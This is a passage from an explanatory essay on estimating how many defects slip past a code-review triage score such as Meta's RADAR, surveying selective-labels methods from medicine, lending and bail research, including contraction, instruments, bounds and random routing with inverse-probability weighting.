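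The advantage over the best single model was 0.004, which Hamamoto and colleagues call marginal. They put more weight on the number of defective modules found. On five of the six datasets, the algorithm found at least 7% more than the average for the four models. On the sixth, Prop, the algorithm and three of the models found none of the 66 defective modules, and the other model found three.

Another approach is to revisit early predictions. In *The Impact of Defect (Re) Prediction on Software Testing*, Murakami, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024) used a bandit algorithm to choose among models built from 8, 16 or 32 other projects. The algorithm's early choices rest on little evidence, so after testing every module, the team predicted the "clean" ones again and retested those that now looked defective. On average, the team found 17% to 46% more defective modules, and AUC did not fall. The project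 had only about 27 defective modules, so the absolute gain was small, averaging between 1.4 and 2.7 modules. A second round of retesting raised the average gain to between 2.1 and 4.0.

A software team could do the same by running each new version of its score on old merged changes that the previous version didn't flag. This would catch mistakes that the new version no longer makes, but not mistakes that both versions make.

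### How close these simulations come to code triage

These studies all simulate testers overlooking defects. The researchers chose a probability that a defect would be overlooked and applied it equally to every defective module predicted clean. In a real company, that probability varies with the kind of code. A uniform probability makes the model's task easier, because at any setting below 100% testers sometimes find defects of each kind. For real code that nobody monitors, the probability may remain at 100% even if the company's average is much lower.

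The data differ from code triage too. The three main datasets have between 256 and 745 modules, and Ant 1.7 came out in 2006. Between 10% and 34% of the modules are defective, far more than the share of Meta's changes that cause outages. When defects are rare, a model has fewer chances to recover from a wrong label, but a company like Meta also has far more data. These models predict defects in whole modules from measurements such as size, while Meta's risk score is based on the edit itself.

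The simulated results also arrive immediately, whereas a real defect may take months to surface. No human reviewers took part, so the experiments cannot show whether people would read a change less carefully because it had a low score. Fedorov and colleagues' finding that recall falls long before AUC does is a useful warning about measurement, but their percentages should not serve as a forecast for a triage system.

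### Hospitals, banks and lenders

Other fields provide larger datasets and more realistic timelines, although the error is often in the opposite direction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. In its simulation, doctors who believe a wrong prediction of death give palliative care instead of treatment, so the prediction comes true and skews the next version of the model.

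The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 10% of the patients, updated it with batches from another 70%, and tested each version on the remaining 20%, whose labels stayed correct. They set the threshold so that the model would raise a false alarm for 20% of survivors, and reset it after each update using the altered records. Over about 50 updates, the actual false alarm rate kept rising while AUC stayed stable. This experiment measures drift over time and, like the software studies, shows that AUC can fail to reveal it.

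Real records also change for reasons unrelated to feedback, so Adam and colleagues compared three versions of another type of model, a random forest, year by year. The version updated every year with correct labels had the highest AUC, followed by the one left unchanged since 1997, and then the one updated every year with feedback in its labels. Feedback lowered AUC in this experiment, so AUC can sometimes reveal a feedback loop.

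False alarms rose fastest when each update used only the latest batch, and slowest when the training data included everything back to the original records. Refitting on just the past year was one of the worst methods, although earlier research on hospital data had recommended it for adapting quickly to change. The original records help because the model had not yet influenced them. A software team could keep similar records from before triage began, when people still reviewed nearly every change.

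The simulation is a worst case when doctors fully trust the model, because every patient wrongly predicted to die then does die. Adam and colleagues found that the effect was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical. An automated threshold leaves less room for scepticism because code changes below it merge without anyone considering the prediction.

Models can also impair each other's performance. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated models that predict death and acute kidney injury in intensive care in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. They used 130,000 admissions at two institutions, according to Belli's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They examined retraining a model after use, building a new one when another was already in use, and using two at once.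 I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the models could impair both their own performance and each other's. Similarly, the outcomes available for retraining RADAR's risk score depend partly on what the language-model reviewer sent to people.

Banks face the problem when they screen applications for fraud. If a bank blocks an application, it never finds out whether the applicant was honest, and it commonly trains the next model as if every blocked application had been fraudulent. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this with more than 500,000 applications to a large bank over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of data, set its threshold on the next month and tested it on the one after. They ran four rounds, each starting a month after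 the last.

In each round they chose the threshold that gave a false alarm rate of 5% according to the bank's records. The true rate was higher and grew, rising among older applicants from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. Choosing separate thresholds to equalise the rates for older and younger applicants did not stop the gap from widening, because those thresholds relied on the same faulty labels. The rise is also drift over time, but the paper reports no parallel run with correct labels, so changes in the applicants may account for part of it.

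Unlike the invented team's mistake, which multiplies missed defects, the bank's multiplies false alarms. In both cases the team's own figures stay on target while the true figures get worse.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated lending over 400 rounds of retraining, with 100,000 applicants in each. The lender accepted anyone whom the model gave at least a 50% chance of repaying, and credit scores shifted in response to the lender's decisions. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from one trained on complete data than the paper's own worst-case method did. Reusing data from earlier rounds, which earlier versions of the model had already filtered, made almost no difference. Older data helps if some of it was collected without a model filtering it, as in Adam and colleagues' study, where the hospital's original records came from before any model was in use.

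The heart study by Schubert and colleagues measures only the bias in evaluation, because they did not retrain any models or follow them over time. One model, trained on a heart condition that can leave an ECG looking normal, ranked untested patients almost backwards. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, 34.3% had a serious heart event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

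They also ran a simulation that varied how doctors chose patients for testing. As the choice moved from random to fully targeted, the score's AUC among untested patients fell from above 0.5 to 0.38. Reweighting the tested patients using only the model's inputs did not fix this, but reweighting them by their true chance of being tested did. Nobody in a hospital knows that chance, but a software team could record each code change's chance of being selected for review.

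None of these experiments involved a code triage system in use. The published figures for RADAR cannot show whether its score drifts, because they are totals for the whole period and count only reverts and incidents. To measure drift, a company would have to review a sample of unflagged changes after each of several retrainings and check whether triage was missing a growing share of defects. Keeping an old version of the score running on the same changes, as Adam and colleagues did with their 1997 model, would also help, since the code itself may have become riskier in the meantime.

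## Estimating the risk of unreviewed changes from existing data

Reviewing a sample of unflagged changes takes time that reviewers are already short of, so a team may prefer to use its existing records to estimate what it is missing. Researchers in lending, criminal justice and medicine have developed several ways to do this, each of which substitutes an assumption for the missing labels.

For the calculations below, suppose that the hypothetical team's reviewers catch every defect in the changes they read. The team then knows about all 300 defects in its 1,000 flagged changes, and about the 30 it has traced to the 9,000 unflagged ones.

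### Extrapolating from reviewed changes

The most direct method is to train a model on the cases with known outcomes to estimate the chance of a bad outcome from the recorded features, then use its estimates to fill in the missing labels. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two versions. The first keeps the known outcomes and uses estimates only for the remaining cases, so an unreviewed change might count as 0.03 of a defect. The second also replaces the known outcomes with estimates, which reduces the effect of chance in individual cases. Both versions give every case a label, so the analyst can measure how any score performs on all of them.

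The method assumes that no hidden information influenced the decisions and that there is overlap. Coston and colleagues tested it on 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45% of them. Nobody knew whether the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers estimated each applicant's probabilities of being funded and of defaulting, then used random draws from those probabilities to simulate a decision and an outcome for everyone. Models that used extrapolation ranked the full set of applicants better than models trained only on funded ones. Testing on funded applicants alone overstated the performance of the models trained only on them.

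The simulated decisions depended only on recorded features and chance, so the test shows how extrapolation performs under favorable conditions. Extrapolation is much harder with a fixed threshold. Suppose the invented team divides its flagged changes into five groups of 200, in order of score, and finds that 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of them are defective. It must then decide what defect rate to assume for the 9,000 changes below the threshold.

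| Assumption about the defect rate below the threshold | Defects in unflagged changes | Share of all defects that triage flags |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps falling by 10 points a group, and so reaches zero at once | 0 | 100% |
| It falls to an average of 2.2% | 200 | 60% |
| It stays at 10% | 900 | 25% |

All three assumptions fit the reviewed changes perfectly. The second is true, but those changes give no evidence for it over the others. The 30 traced defects rule out the first, but the team would need data from outside its review findings to know about them. Reviewing more changes above the threshold would measure the five known rates more precisely but would not help the team choose between the three assumptions.

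A doubly robust estimator, which combines extrapolation with weighting and needs only one of the two to be right, may fail in the same situation. When Valdrighi and colleagues tried one in their lending simulation, its results diverged. They suggest that deciding loans by a threshold violated its assumptions.

RADAR provides slightly more data for extrapolation, because the score is only one of its checks. Under the rules Adams and colleagues describe, low-scored changes by people outside an on-call rotation still go to a reviewer, and so do many human-written changes with scores low enough for a bot's change to merge without review. Meta therefore has review findings for many low-scored changes. To use them, it would have to assume that a low-scored change by an engineer who is not on call is as risky as a similar one by an engineer who is, or that a person's change is as risky as a bot's.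 I trust the first assumption more than the second, since bots and people probably make different mistakes.

### Contraction

*Contraction* avoids prediction by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced the method for bail decisions. The method assumes that the judges hear comparable cases, as they do when a court assigns cases at random.

Suppose a lenient judge hears ten cases and releases eight defendants. A stricter judge hears ten comparable cases and releases six, two of whom miss their court date. An analyst wants to know whether a model would do better than the stricter judge. The model scores the eight defendants whom the lenient judge released:

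| Model's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The analyst then works through these steps:

1. Rank the lenient judge's released defendants by score.
2. Starting from the highest score, move defendants from "released" to "detained" until the release rate matches the stricter judge's. Here that means detaining two people, which leaves six released out of ten.
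3. Count the failures among those still released, and divide by all the cases the lenient judge heard. One of the six missed court, so the failure rate is 10%.
4. Compare this with the stricter judge's rate at the same level of release, which is two in ten, or 20%.

On these figures, the model does better, though a real comparison would need far more than ten cases. The method works because the lenient judge released everyone the simulated rule releases, so the analyst knows all the outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot evaluate a rule that releases more than 80% of defendants. The two people the lenient judge detained also stay detained, even if the model would have released them. The result therefore describes the model combined with that judge's decisions, and the model alone could perform differently.

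In code review, labels come from the changes that people read, so the most useful decision-maker is the one who reviews the most. Suppose two teams each handle 1,000 comparable changes. The cautious team reviews 300 and finds 36 defects, and the relaxed team reviews 100 and finds 20. To test a new score, an analyst ranks the cautious team's 300 reviewed changes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. If those contain 26 of the 36 defects, reviewing them would find six more defects than the relaxed team found with the same number of reviews. It would still miss the other ten, plus any defects in the 700 changes that the cautious team did not review.

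A team that uses one central score with one threshold cannot make this comparison, because the same change goes to the same place whoever submits it. The team can still evaluate a rule that would review only some of the changes it reviews now. For example, the invented team knows that it would let 20 more defects through each month if it stopped reading its 200 lowest-scoring flagged changes. It cannot evaluate a rule that would flag changes it does not review now, or find out what its current threshold misses.

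Meta's organisations set their own thresholds, so the same kind of bot change may merge without review in one organisation and go to a reviewer in another. Adams and colleagues say these thresholds reflect each organisation's appetite for risk. An organisation might choose a loose threshold because its code is well tested or because a failure there would do little harm. Its changes would then not be comparable with those of a stricter organisation.

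RADAR's treatment of runbooks allows a closer comparison. Changes between the 20th and 50th percentiles of risk can merge without human review if they come from an allowlisted runbook, but need it if they come from an ordinary one. Meta could use the defect rate among the reviewed changes to estimate the rate among the unreviewed ones. Runbooks are allowlisted for their good safety records, so the estimate would probably be too high, but it could still serve as a rough upper bound.

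### Decision-makers as an instrument

Chen and colleagues put comparisons of this kind on a firmer footing by treating the assignment of decision-makers as an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. An instrument is something that affects whether a case gets a label but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

- Relevance: the decision-makers must differ in how often they choose to label similar cases.
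- Independence: which decision-maker gets a case must be unrelated to its hidden risk, once the analyst has allowed for recorded features. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Exclusion: the decision-maker must affect the recorded label only by deciding whether there will be one.

Chen and colleagues point out that the third condition holds automatically in their setting, because any label that is observed is correct. It could fail in code review if a lead engineer who sends more changes to review also runs a team of more careful reviewers, who find more of the defects in whatever they read.

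If the conditions hold, the simplest estimate of the defect rate among changes with features *X* is:

P(*Y*=1 | *X*) = Cov(*DY*, *Z* | *X*) / Cov(*D*, *Z* | *X*)

Here *Z* is the decision-maker, *D* is 1 if the change goes to review, *Y* is 1 if the change is defective, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. With only two decision-makers, the formula reduces to the difference in defects found divided by the difference in changes reviewed. Suppose two lead engineers each receive 1,000 changes at random from the same stream, and their results match those of the cautious and relaxed teams. The estimate is then (36 − 20) / (300 − 100), or 8%.

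If the cautious engineer reviews everything that the relaxed one would, this 8% is the defect rate among the 200 extra changes. The formula uses it as the rate for all changes with the same features. But suppose the true rate is 5%, or 50 defects in every 1,000 changes. The 700 changes that neither engineer would review then contain 14 defects, a rate of 2%. The estimate is too high because the cautious engineer chose the extra changes for looking riskier than those 700.

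To rule this out, Chen and colleagues need a further assumption. Among changes that look alike in the records, the increase in the chance of review from one decision-maker to the other must be unrelated to the hidden risk. They prove that the formula is correct if and only if this holds, but they consider the assumption overly strong. It would require the cautious engineer to choose the extra reviews no better than at random, whereas a company would hope that a lead engineer can pick out the riskier changes.

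Random assignment is valuable even without that assumption. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 study of bail judges in New York City, in which Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to show that an algorithm could outperform some of the judges. Cases were assigned almost at random, so a difference between two judges' results reflected their decisions more than the cases they received. Without random assignment, a lenient judge with few failures might have had easier cases. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later applied the same idea to immigration detention.

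RADAR may contain an accidental experiment of this kind. Adams and colleagues write that a change goes to a human reviewer if it fails any check, and one check limits how many changes a runbook can land in a day. For some runbooks, the limit is 2,000. The 2,001st change would then be reviewed when the 1,999th was not, perhaps only because it arrived a few minutes later. Meta could estimate the defect rate among changes that merged unreviewed from what reviewers found in changes that exceeded the limit but would have passed every other check. The estimate would be wrong if the agent tackled easy files first, and it would cover only runbooks busy enough to reach their limit. Adams and colleagues don't report this analysis, but it would need no new reviews.

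### Reporting a range

When the data cannot determine a single figure, a team can report the range its assumptions allow. For the invented team, the simplest range is very wide, but modest assumptions narrow it.

| Assumption about the 9,000 unflagged changes | Defects among them | Share of all defects that triage flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 30 traced defects | 30 to 9,000 | 3% to 91% |
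| They are defective no more often than the lowest-scoring flagged changes, at 10% | 30 to 900 | 25% to 91% |
| The team traces between 10% and 50% of the defects in them | 60 to 300 | 50% to 83% |

The true figure of 60% lies in all three ranges. The second row assumes that the score gets the broad order of risk right. This assumption concerns the average rate among unflagged changes, so a few small blind spots would not invalidate it, but a large one could. The third row gives the narrowest range, but someone on the team has to be able to justify the 10% and the 50%. If the team traced only 5% of these defects, there would be 600 of them, twice the top of the range.

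A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a manager will accept up to 400 defects a month in unreviewed changes, the third row justifies the current threshold, but the second does not. Comparing the rows also shows which assumption the decision depends on, and therefore what the team should investigate.

An instrument can also narrow a range. Based on the relaxed engineer's results, between 2% and 92% of changes could be defective, since 20 of the 1,000 are known to be defective and 900 are unread. The cautious engineer's results give a range of 3.6% to 73.6%. If both engineers receive changes at random, the true rate is the same for each, so it must lie in both ranges. In this example, the cautious engineer's range lies within the other, so the relaxed engineer's results add nothing. The gain is larger when analysts divide the changes by their features and different engineers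 are cautious about different kinds of changes.

Chen and colleagues derive such ranges for a classifier's error rate, building on earlier bounds by the economist Charles Manski. They also describe a 2022 paper by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, which uses an instrument to find a range for how well an existing risk score predicts when hidden information may have influenced the decisions. This is closer to what a triage team needs, because the team usually has a score already and wants to know how far to trust it.

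### Retraining against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues use ranges to retrain a model as well as to evaluate one. Labelled cases enter the training objective as usual. For each unlabelled case, the analyst supplies a lowest and highest plausible rate of bad outcomes, *l* and *u*, and the model pays this penalty:

ℓ(0) + ln(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ))

In code review terms, ℓ(0) is the model's loss if the change is clean, and Δ is the extra loss if it is defective. If the true defect rate for such changes is α, the average loss is ℓ(0) + αΔ, which is largest when α is at one end of the range. The formula is a smooth upper bound on that worst case, so training can minimise it without the true rate.

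The penalty keeps the model from giving confident scores to changes that nobody has read. If the model can give a group of unread changes any score, the penalty is smallest at a score of 50% when the range is 0% to 100%, and at about 6% when the range is 0% to 10%.

In their own example of small and large edits, every change is defective, people read only the large 10%, and ordinary retraining gave the small ones a 0.7% chance of being defective. If the analyst knows nothing about small edits and uses the range from 0% to 100%, worst-case training minimizes the average penalty when θ is about 0.11. Large edits then get 52.6% and small edits 47.4%, close to the 50% that complete data would give to both. This removes the false confidence about small edits, but they still fall just below the 50% threshold and merge unread. The next round of retraining therefore has the same labels, and the model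 doesn't change.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of worst-case retraining produces a model within a bounded distance of the one that complete labels would produce. For the kind of model they use, the bound is proportional to the share of cases without labels multiplied by the average width of those cases' ranges. A code triage team may have no labels for 90% of its changes, so the guarantee is weak unless the ranges are narrow.

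To narrow these ranges, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar risks. Suppose the defect rate is 10% at the threshold and can change by at most half a percentage point for each percentile of the score. Ten percentiles below the threshold, it must then be between 5% and 15%, and forty percentiles below, between 0% and 30%. In the lending simulation, this assumption reduced the average width of the range for rejected applicants from 100 percentage points to about 8. The simulated lender knew exactly how fast the risk could change, but setting that limit 50% too high or too low left the model's average loss unchanged to three decimal places, so the method did not need the exact limit in this setting.

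The assumption suits credit scores better than code. An applicant with a slightly lower credit score is probably a slightly worse risk, but a single-character difference can make an edit take down a service. A team could measure similarity another way, such as by the purpose of a change, but it would still need to know how fast the risk can vary. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be learned from the accepted cases alone when the threshold is fixed. When they estimated it from data instead of assuming it, they used a small set of applicants the lender had accepted at random.

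### Expert judgement in place of outcomes

Another way to fill in the missing labels is to ask people what they think the labels would be. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended the earlier work on the Allegheny child maltreatment hotline, which used near-unanimous decisions as labels. In most organisations only one expert sees each case, so nobody can directly observe whether experts agree.

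Their method uses a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimates how much each expert's past decisions contributed to each prediction. If the model's confidence is high and the prediction does not depend mainly on one or two experts, they infer that most experts would have made the same decision and use it as the label. Otherwise, they use the recorded outcome. At the hotline, this significantly improved precision for cases that staff considered high-risk but that the recorded outcome, removal of a child from home, did not fully capture.

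De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot show whether they do. This objection is serious in code triage because the engineers a team would ask often chose the model's inputs, wrote the fixed rules and decided which change caused each past incident. If they have always thought of configuration edits as harmless, the model has probably learned the same thing from them. Their agreement with a low score would then look like independent confirmation, even though the score was based on their own beliefs.

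A language model can't supply the missing labels if it already takes part in triage. In RADAR, nearly every change that the score lets through also needs a "safe" verdict from the language-model reviewer before it can merge without human review. Using those verdicts as labels would mark every change merged this way as clean.

The largest recent test of expert guesses is *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,497 intensive care patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors withdrew life support or another condition, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five experts had read a summary of each of these cases and chosen one of seven answers, from no chance of recovery to more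 likely than not. The researchers converted the answers to probabilities and averaged them.

They then trained models, varying how strongly the training favored agreement with the experts. For patients with known outcomes, they measured AUC and the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). For the other patients, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

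| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate pressure to match experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong pressure to match experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

These models have similar AUCs, but the first gives patients with unknown outcomes a far higher chance of recovery than the experts do, and the third agrees with the experts but does badly on patients whose outcomes are known. Its Brier score on those patients is 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. The third model agrees with the experts partly because it gives nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including many who recovered.

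The study cannot show which model is right about the patients with unknown outcomes. Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are guesses that may be wrong. These outcomes are unknown partly because doctors were pessimistic about the patients, and the experts, who are from the same profession, may share that pessimism. But the 41-point gap shows how far a model trained on labelled cases can differ from expert opinion on unlabelled ones without any sign of a problem in its AUC.

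A software team could at least test its experts first, by mixing changes that later caused traced incidents with ordinary ones, removing any hint of the outcome and asking engineers to rate them all. If the engineers rated only 6 of the invented team's 30 traced defects as risky, their judgment would be weak evidence that other unflagged changes were safe. The test is imperfect because traced defects may be easier to spot than untraced ones. Unlike a doctor whose patient has died, a software team can also still read the change, so the alternative to a quick expert guess is a proper review.

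### RADAR's move from the 25th to the 50th percentile

During RADAR's rollout, Meta relaxed the score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. People had been reviewing the changes between those two thresholds, many of which could now merge without review. This is a nearly ideal opportunity to learn from existing data, because Meta has review findings for changes in this score range from before the switch and outcomes for unreviewed ones from after it.

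Before the switch, Meta could have estimated how many defects would merge without human review under the new rule. It could have taken past changes from the band, run the language-model reviewer on any it had not already assessed, and kept those that would have passed every check except the old threshold. People had reviewed all of these changes, so the number of defects they found would give a rough estimate. This is contraction with a single decision-maker, and it works because the changes people review under the new rule are a subset of those they reviewed under the old one.

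After the switch, Meta could compare reverts and incidents in the new band with those from before. Other things may also have changed, so it would need a comparison group that the switch did not affect, such as the safest 25% of changes. Suppose reverts in the new band rose from 4 to 9 per 1,000 changes, while reverts among the safest 25% rose from 3 to 4. The extra rise of 4 per 1,000 would estimate the effect of removing human review, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

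Severe incidents would be too rare for this comparison. Adams and colleagues give no absolute incident rate. If other changes at Meta cause outages at the rate Liu and colleagues reported, about two in a thousand, one-fiftieth of that would be about four incidents in 100,000 changes. Even if losing review doubled that to eight, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reverts and review findings are more common, so they would show an effect much sooner.

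Adams and colleagues publish neither comparison. They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes and that 26.31% pass RADAR Verification. They present both as improvements that followed the switch, but give no earlier figure for either. RADAR Verification also handles human-written changes, where the default threshold is the safest 5%, so it is unclear how moving a threshold from 25% to 50% would have affected it. For safety, they report only RADAR's overall revert and incident rates, and they acknowledge that changes to the models, validation rules and list of approved sources may have coincided with the switch.

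Those totals could conceal a high revert rate in the new band. RADAR's overall revert rate is one-third of the rate for other changes. If a quarter of the changes that RADAR assessed came from the new band and the rest had no reverts, the new band's rate would be four times RADAR's average, or a third higher than the rate for other changes. The true rate is almost certainly lower than this upper bound, since the safest changes must have had some reverts, but the published total does not rule it out.

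The same calculation is much more reassuring about incidents. RADAR's overall incident rate is one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes, so the new band's rate could be at most four-fiftieths, or 8%, of the rate for other changes. If the band supplied only a tenth of RADAR's changes, that limit would rise to 20%. The published figures on severe incidents therefore support Meta's decision, unless the new band was a very small part of the total. They do not support Adams and colleagues' more general conclusion that a wider threshold can admit more changes without a proportional rise in incidents. To establish that, Meta would have to publish separate rates for the changes on either side of the old threshold.

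## Random routing with known probabilities

Meta could have learned from moving its threshold because people had once reviewed the kinds of changes that it later let merge unread. If nobody has ever reviewed a certain kind of change, a team can get the missing labels by sending a few of them, chosen at random, to review. The team keeps its threshold, but software also gives each unflagged change a small chance, say 2%, of going to review. The *routing probability*, the recorded chance that a given change would go to review, is then 100% above the threshold and 2% below it, instead of zero.

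Random routing restores overlap because every kind of change has some chance of review. The random choice also doesn't depend on hidden information, such as an author's doubts about a change, so the sampled changes differ from the other unflagged ones only by chance.

### Weighting by the routing probability

The reviewed changes still overrepresent flagged ones, with 1,000 flagged changes and only 180 of the 9,000 unflagged ones. To correct for this, the team weights each defect by the inverse of the probability that its change would be reviewed, so a defect in a change with a one-in-fifty chance of review counts as 50. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) credits this method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

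Let *p*ᵢ be the routing probability of change *i*. *D*ᵢ is 1 if the change goes to review and 0 if it does not, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if a reviewer who read it would find a defect. The estimated number of such defects is:

Σ *D*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

The team needs to know *Y*ᵢ only for reviewed changes, because *D*ᵢ is 0 for the rest. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the draw. Only *D*ᵢ is random, and its average is *p*ᵢ, so each change contributes on average:

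E[*D*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ] = (*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × E[*D*ᵢ] = (*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × *p*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ

Adding up the contributions gives the true total. This requires the draw to be unrelated to *Y*ᵢ and every *p*ᵢ to be above zero. A fixed threshold fails the second condition because it sets *p*ᵢ to zero for unflagged changes.

### How many reviews it takes

The invented team's 9,000 unflagged changes contain 200 defects, of which reviewers would find 160 if they read everything. Suppose they read a 2% sample, which is 180 changes, and find three defects. Each counts as 50, so the estimate is 150, which is close to 160 partly by luck. Reviewers could easily have found one defect, or seven. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three. Multiplying by 50 gives a range of 31 to 438 defects for the estimate.

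| | 2% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews a month | 180 | 900 |
| Defects found | 3 | 16 |
| Weight of each | 50 | 10 |
| Estimated defects that reviewers could find (95% range) | 150 (31 to 438) | 160 (91 to 260) |
| Estimated defects in all, if reviewers catch 80% (95% range) | 188 (39 to 548) | 200 (114 to 325) |
| Share of defects that triage flags (95% range) | 62% (35% to 89%) | 60% (48% to 72%) |

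The last row compares these estimates with the 240 defects that reviewers found in flagged changes. The reviewers' catch rate cancels out of this comparison if they find the same share of defects in flagged and unflagged changes. One month of 2% sampling hardly rules out the misleading 89% that the team calculated from its original records. The 10% sample does, but it nearly doubles the number of reviews.

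A rough formula gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin of error. The typical error in a Poisson count is its square root, so to estimate the total to within a fraction *r*, 95% of the time, the team needs about:

*n* = (1.96 / *r*)² / *q*

Here *q* is the share of unflagged changes in which a reviewer would find a defect, which is 1.8% for this team. Estimating *q* to within 50% takes about 860 reviews, and estimating it to within 20% takes about 5,400. At 180 reviews a month, 5,400 reviews would take two and a half years, and the team would probably have retrained the score several times by then.

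The extra reviews also take time from other work. Suppose the team made room for 180 of them by no longer reading its lowest-scoring flagged changes, about 10% of which are defective. Each month it would miss about 14 defects that reviewers would have caught, and find about three new ones. The sample is therefore a poor way to catch defects and is mainly useful for measurement.

Severe defects are too rare to measure by random sampling. If two of the 200 defects would cause a serious outage, a 2% sample has a 4% chance of including either of them in a given month. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because 180 reviews with no severe defects are consistent with up to about 150 among the 9,000 changes. A team can use random sampling to estimate how many ordinary defects it is missing, but for severe ones it still needs incident records or a deliberate choice of which low-scored changes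 to read.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

The team estimates the 200 actual defects by dividing the 160 detectable ones by the share that reviewers catch. It has to measure that share, for example by planting known defects and counting how many the reviewers miss. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar audit, where an automated checker found 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95% range for its catch rate was 55% to 95%. At those rates, 160 detectable defects could mean 168 to 291 actual ones, before allowing for chance in the sample. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

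False alarms matter more in this sample than among flagged changes, because nearly all the sampled changes are clean. Suppose reviewers wrongly report a defect in one of every 200 clean changes. In a 10% sample, they would report about four false defects along with the 16 real ones, and the estimated total would rise from 160 to about 200. A second engineer should therefore confirm each defect before it is counted.

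Reviewers may also read less carefully if they know that a change had a low score. If their catch rate on the 10% sample fell from 80% to 50%, they would find 10 of its 20 defects. The team would scale this up to 100, divide by 0.8 and estimate 125 defects in total, when there were 200. The score would look more accurate than it was, because low scores would themselves cause reviewers to find fewer defects. To avoid this, a team can hide the score and mix the sampled changes into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers can't tell why they received a change.

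AI assistance could also distort the count. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no more serious ones. If the team gives its reviewers such a tool halfway through the year, the estimated number of defects could rise even if the code is no worse. Counting serious and minor findings separately would make this distortion easier to notice.

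### Scoring other rules from the same records

The team can also use its sample to estimate what a different threshold or a new model would have caught, which is called *counterfactual evaluation*. It can calculate any score for an old change without a new label. It then takes the reviewed changes that the alternative rule would have flagged and adds up their defects, using the weights from the rule that was actually in force. The table does this for four rules, using invented results from a month with a 10% sample.

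| Rule | Changes flagged | Defects found above the current threshold (weight 1) | Defects found in the random sample (weight 10) | Estimated defects caught | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 1,000 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 60% |
| Higher threshold | 800 | 224 | 0 | 224 | 56% |
| Lower threshold | 2,000 | 240 | 6 | 300 | 75% |
| New model | 1,000 | 210 | 8 | 290 | 73% |

The new model catches an estimated 50 more defects than the current one for the same number of reviews. Without the weights, it would appear to catch 85% of the known defects (218 of 256), compared with 94% for the current model, and the team would probably reject it. The estimated advantage is uncertain because it depends on eight findings in the random sample. Allowing for chance in that count, the advantage could be as small as 5 defects or as large as 128.

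An ordinary A/B test, which runs two rules side by side on live cases, needs new data for each rule it compares. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system built to avoid this by logging the information available for each decision, the action taken, the probability of that action and the result. The error in the system's estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules compared, so a billion rules need about as much data as 21 A/B tests. But the error also grows as the smallest action probability shrinks.

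The best practical test of the method comes from advertising. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports an experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used cut-offs to decide which ads to display prominently. For five weeks, the researchers multiplied the cut-offs on each page by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected 22 million pages. They used this data to estimate the effect of lowering the cut-offs by about 18%. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate group of pages where the cut-offs were lowered. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

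A software team could vary its threshold in the same way. This would concentrate the extra reviews on changes just below the usual threshold but leave changes with very low scores unread. In the Bing experiment, too, the estimates became much less certain outside the range of cut-offs the researchers tried. The invented team has only 10,000 changes a month, and most companies would have far fewer than 22 million.

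### Adding a model's predictions
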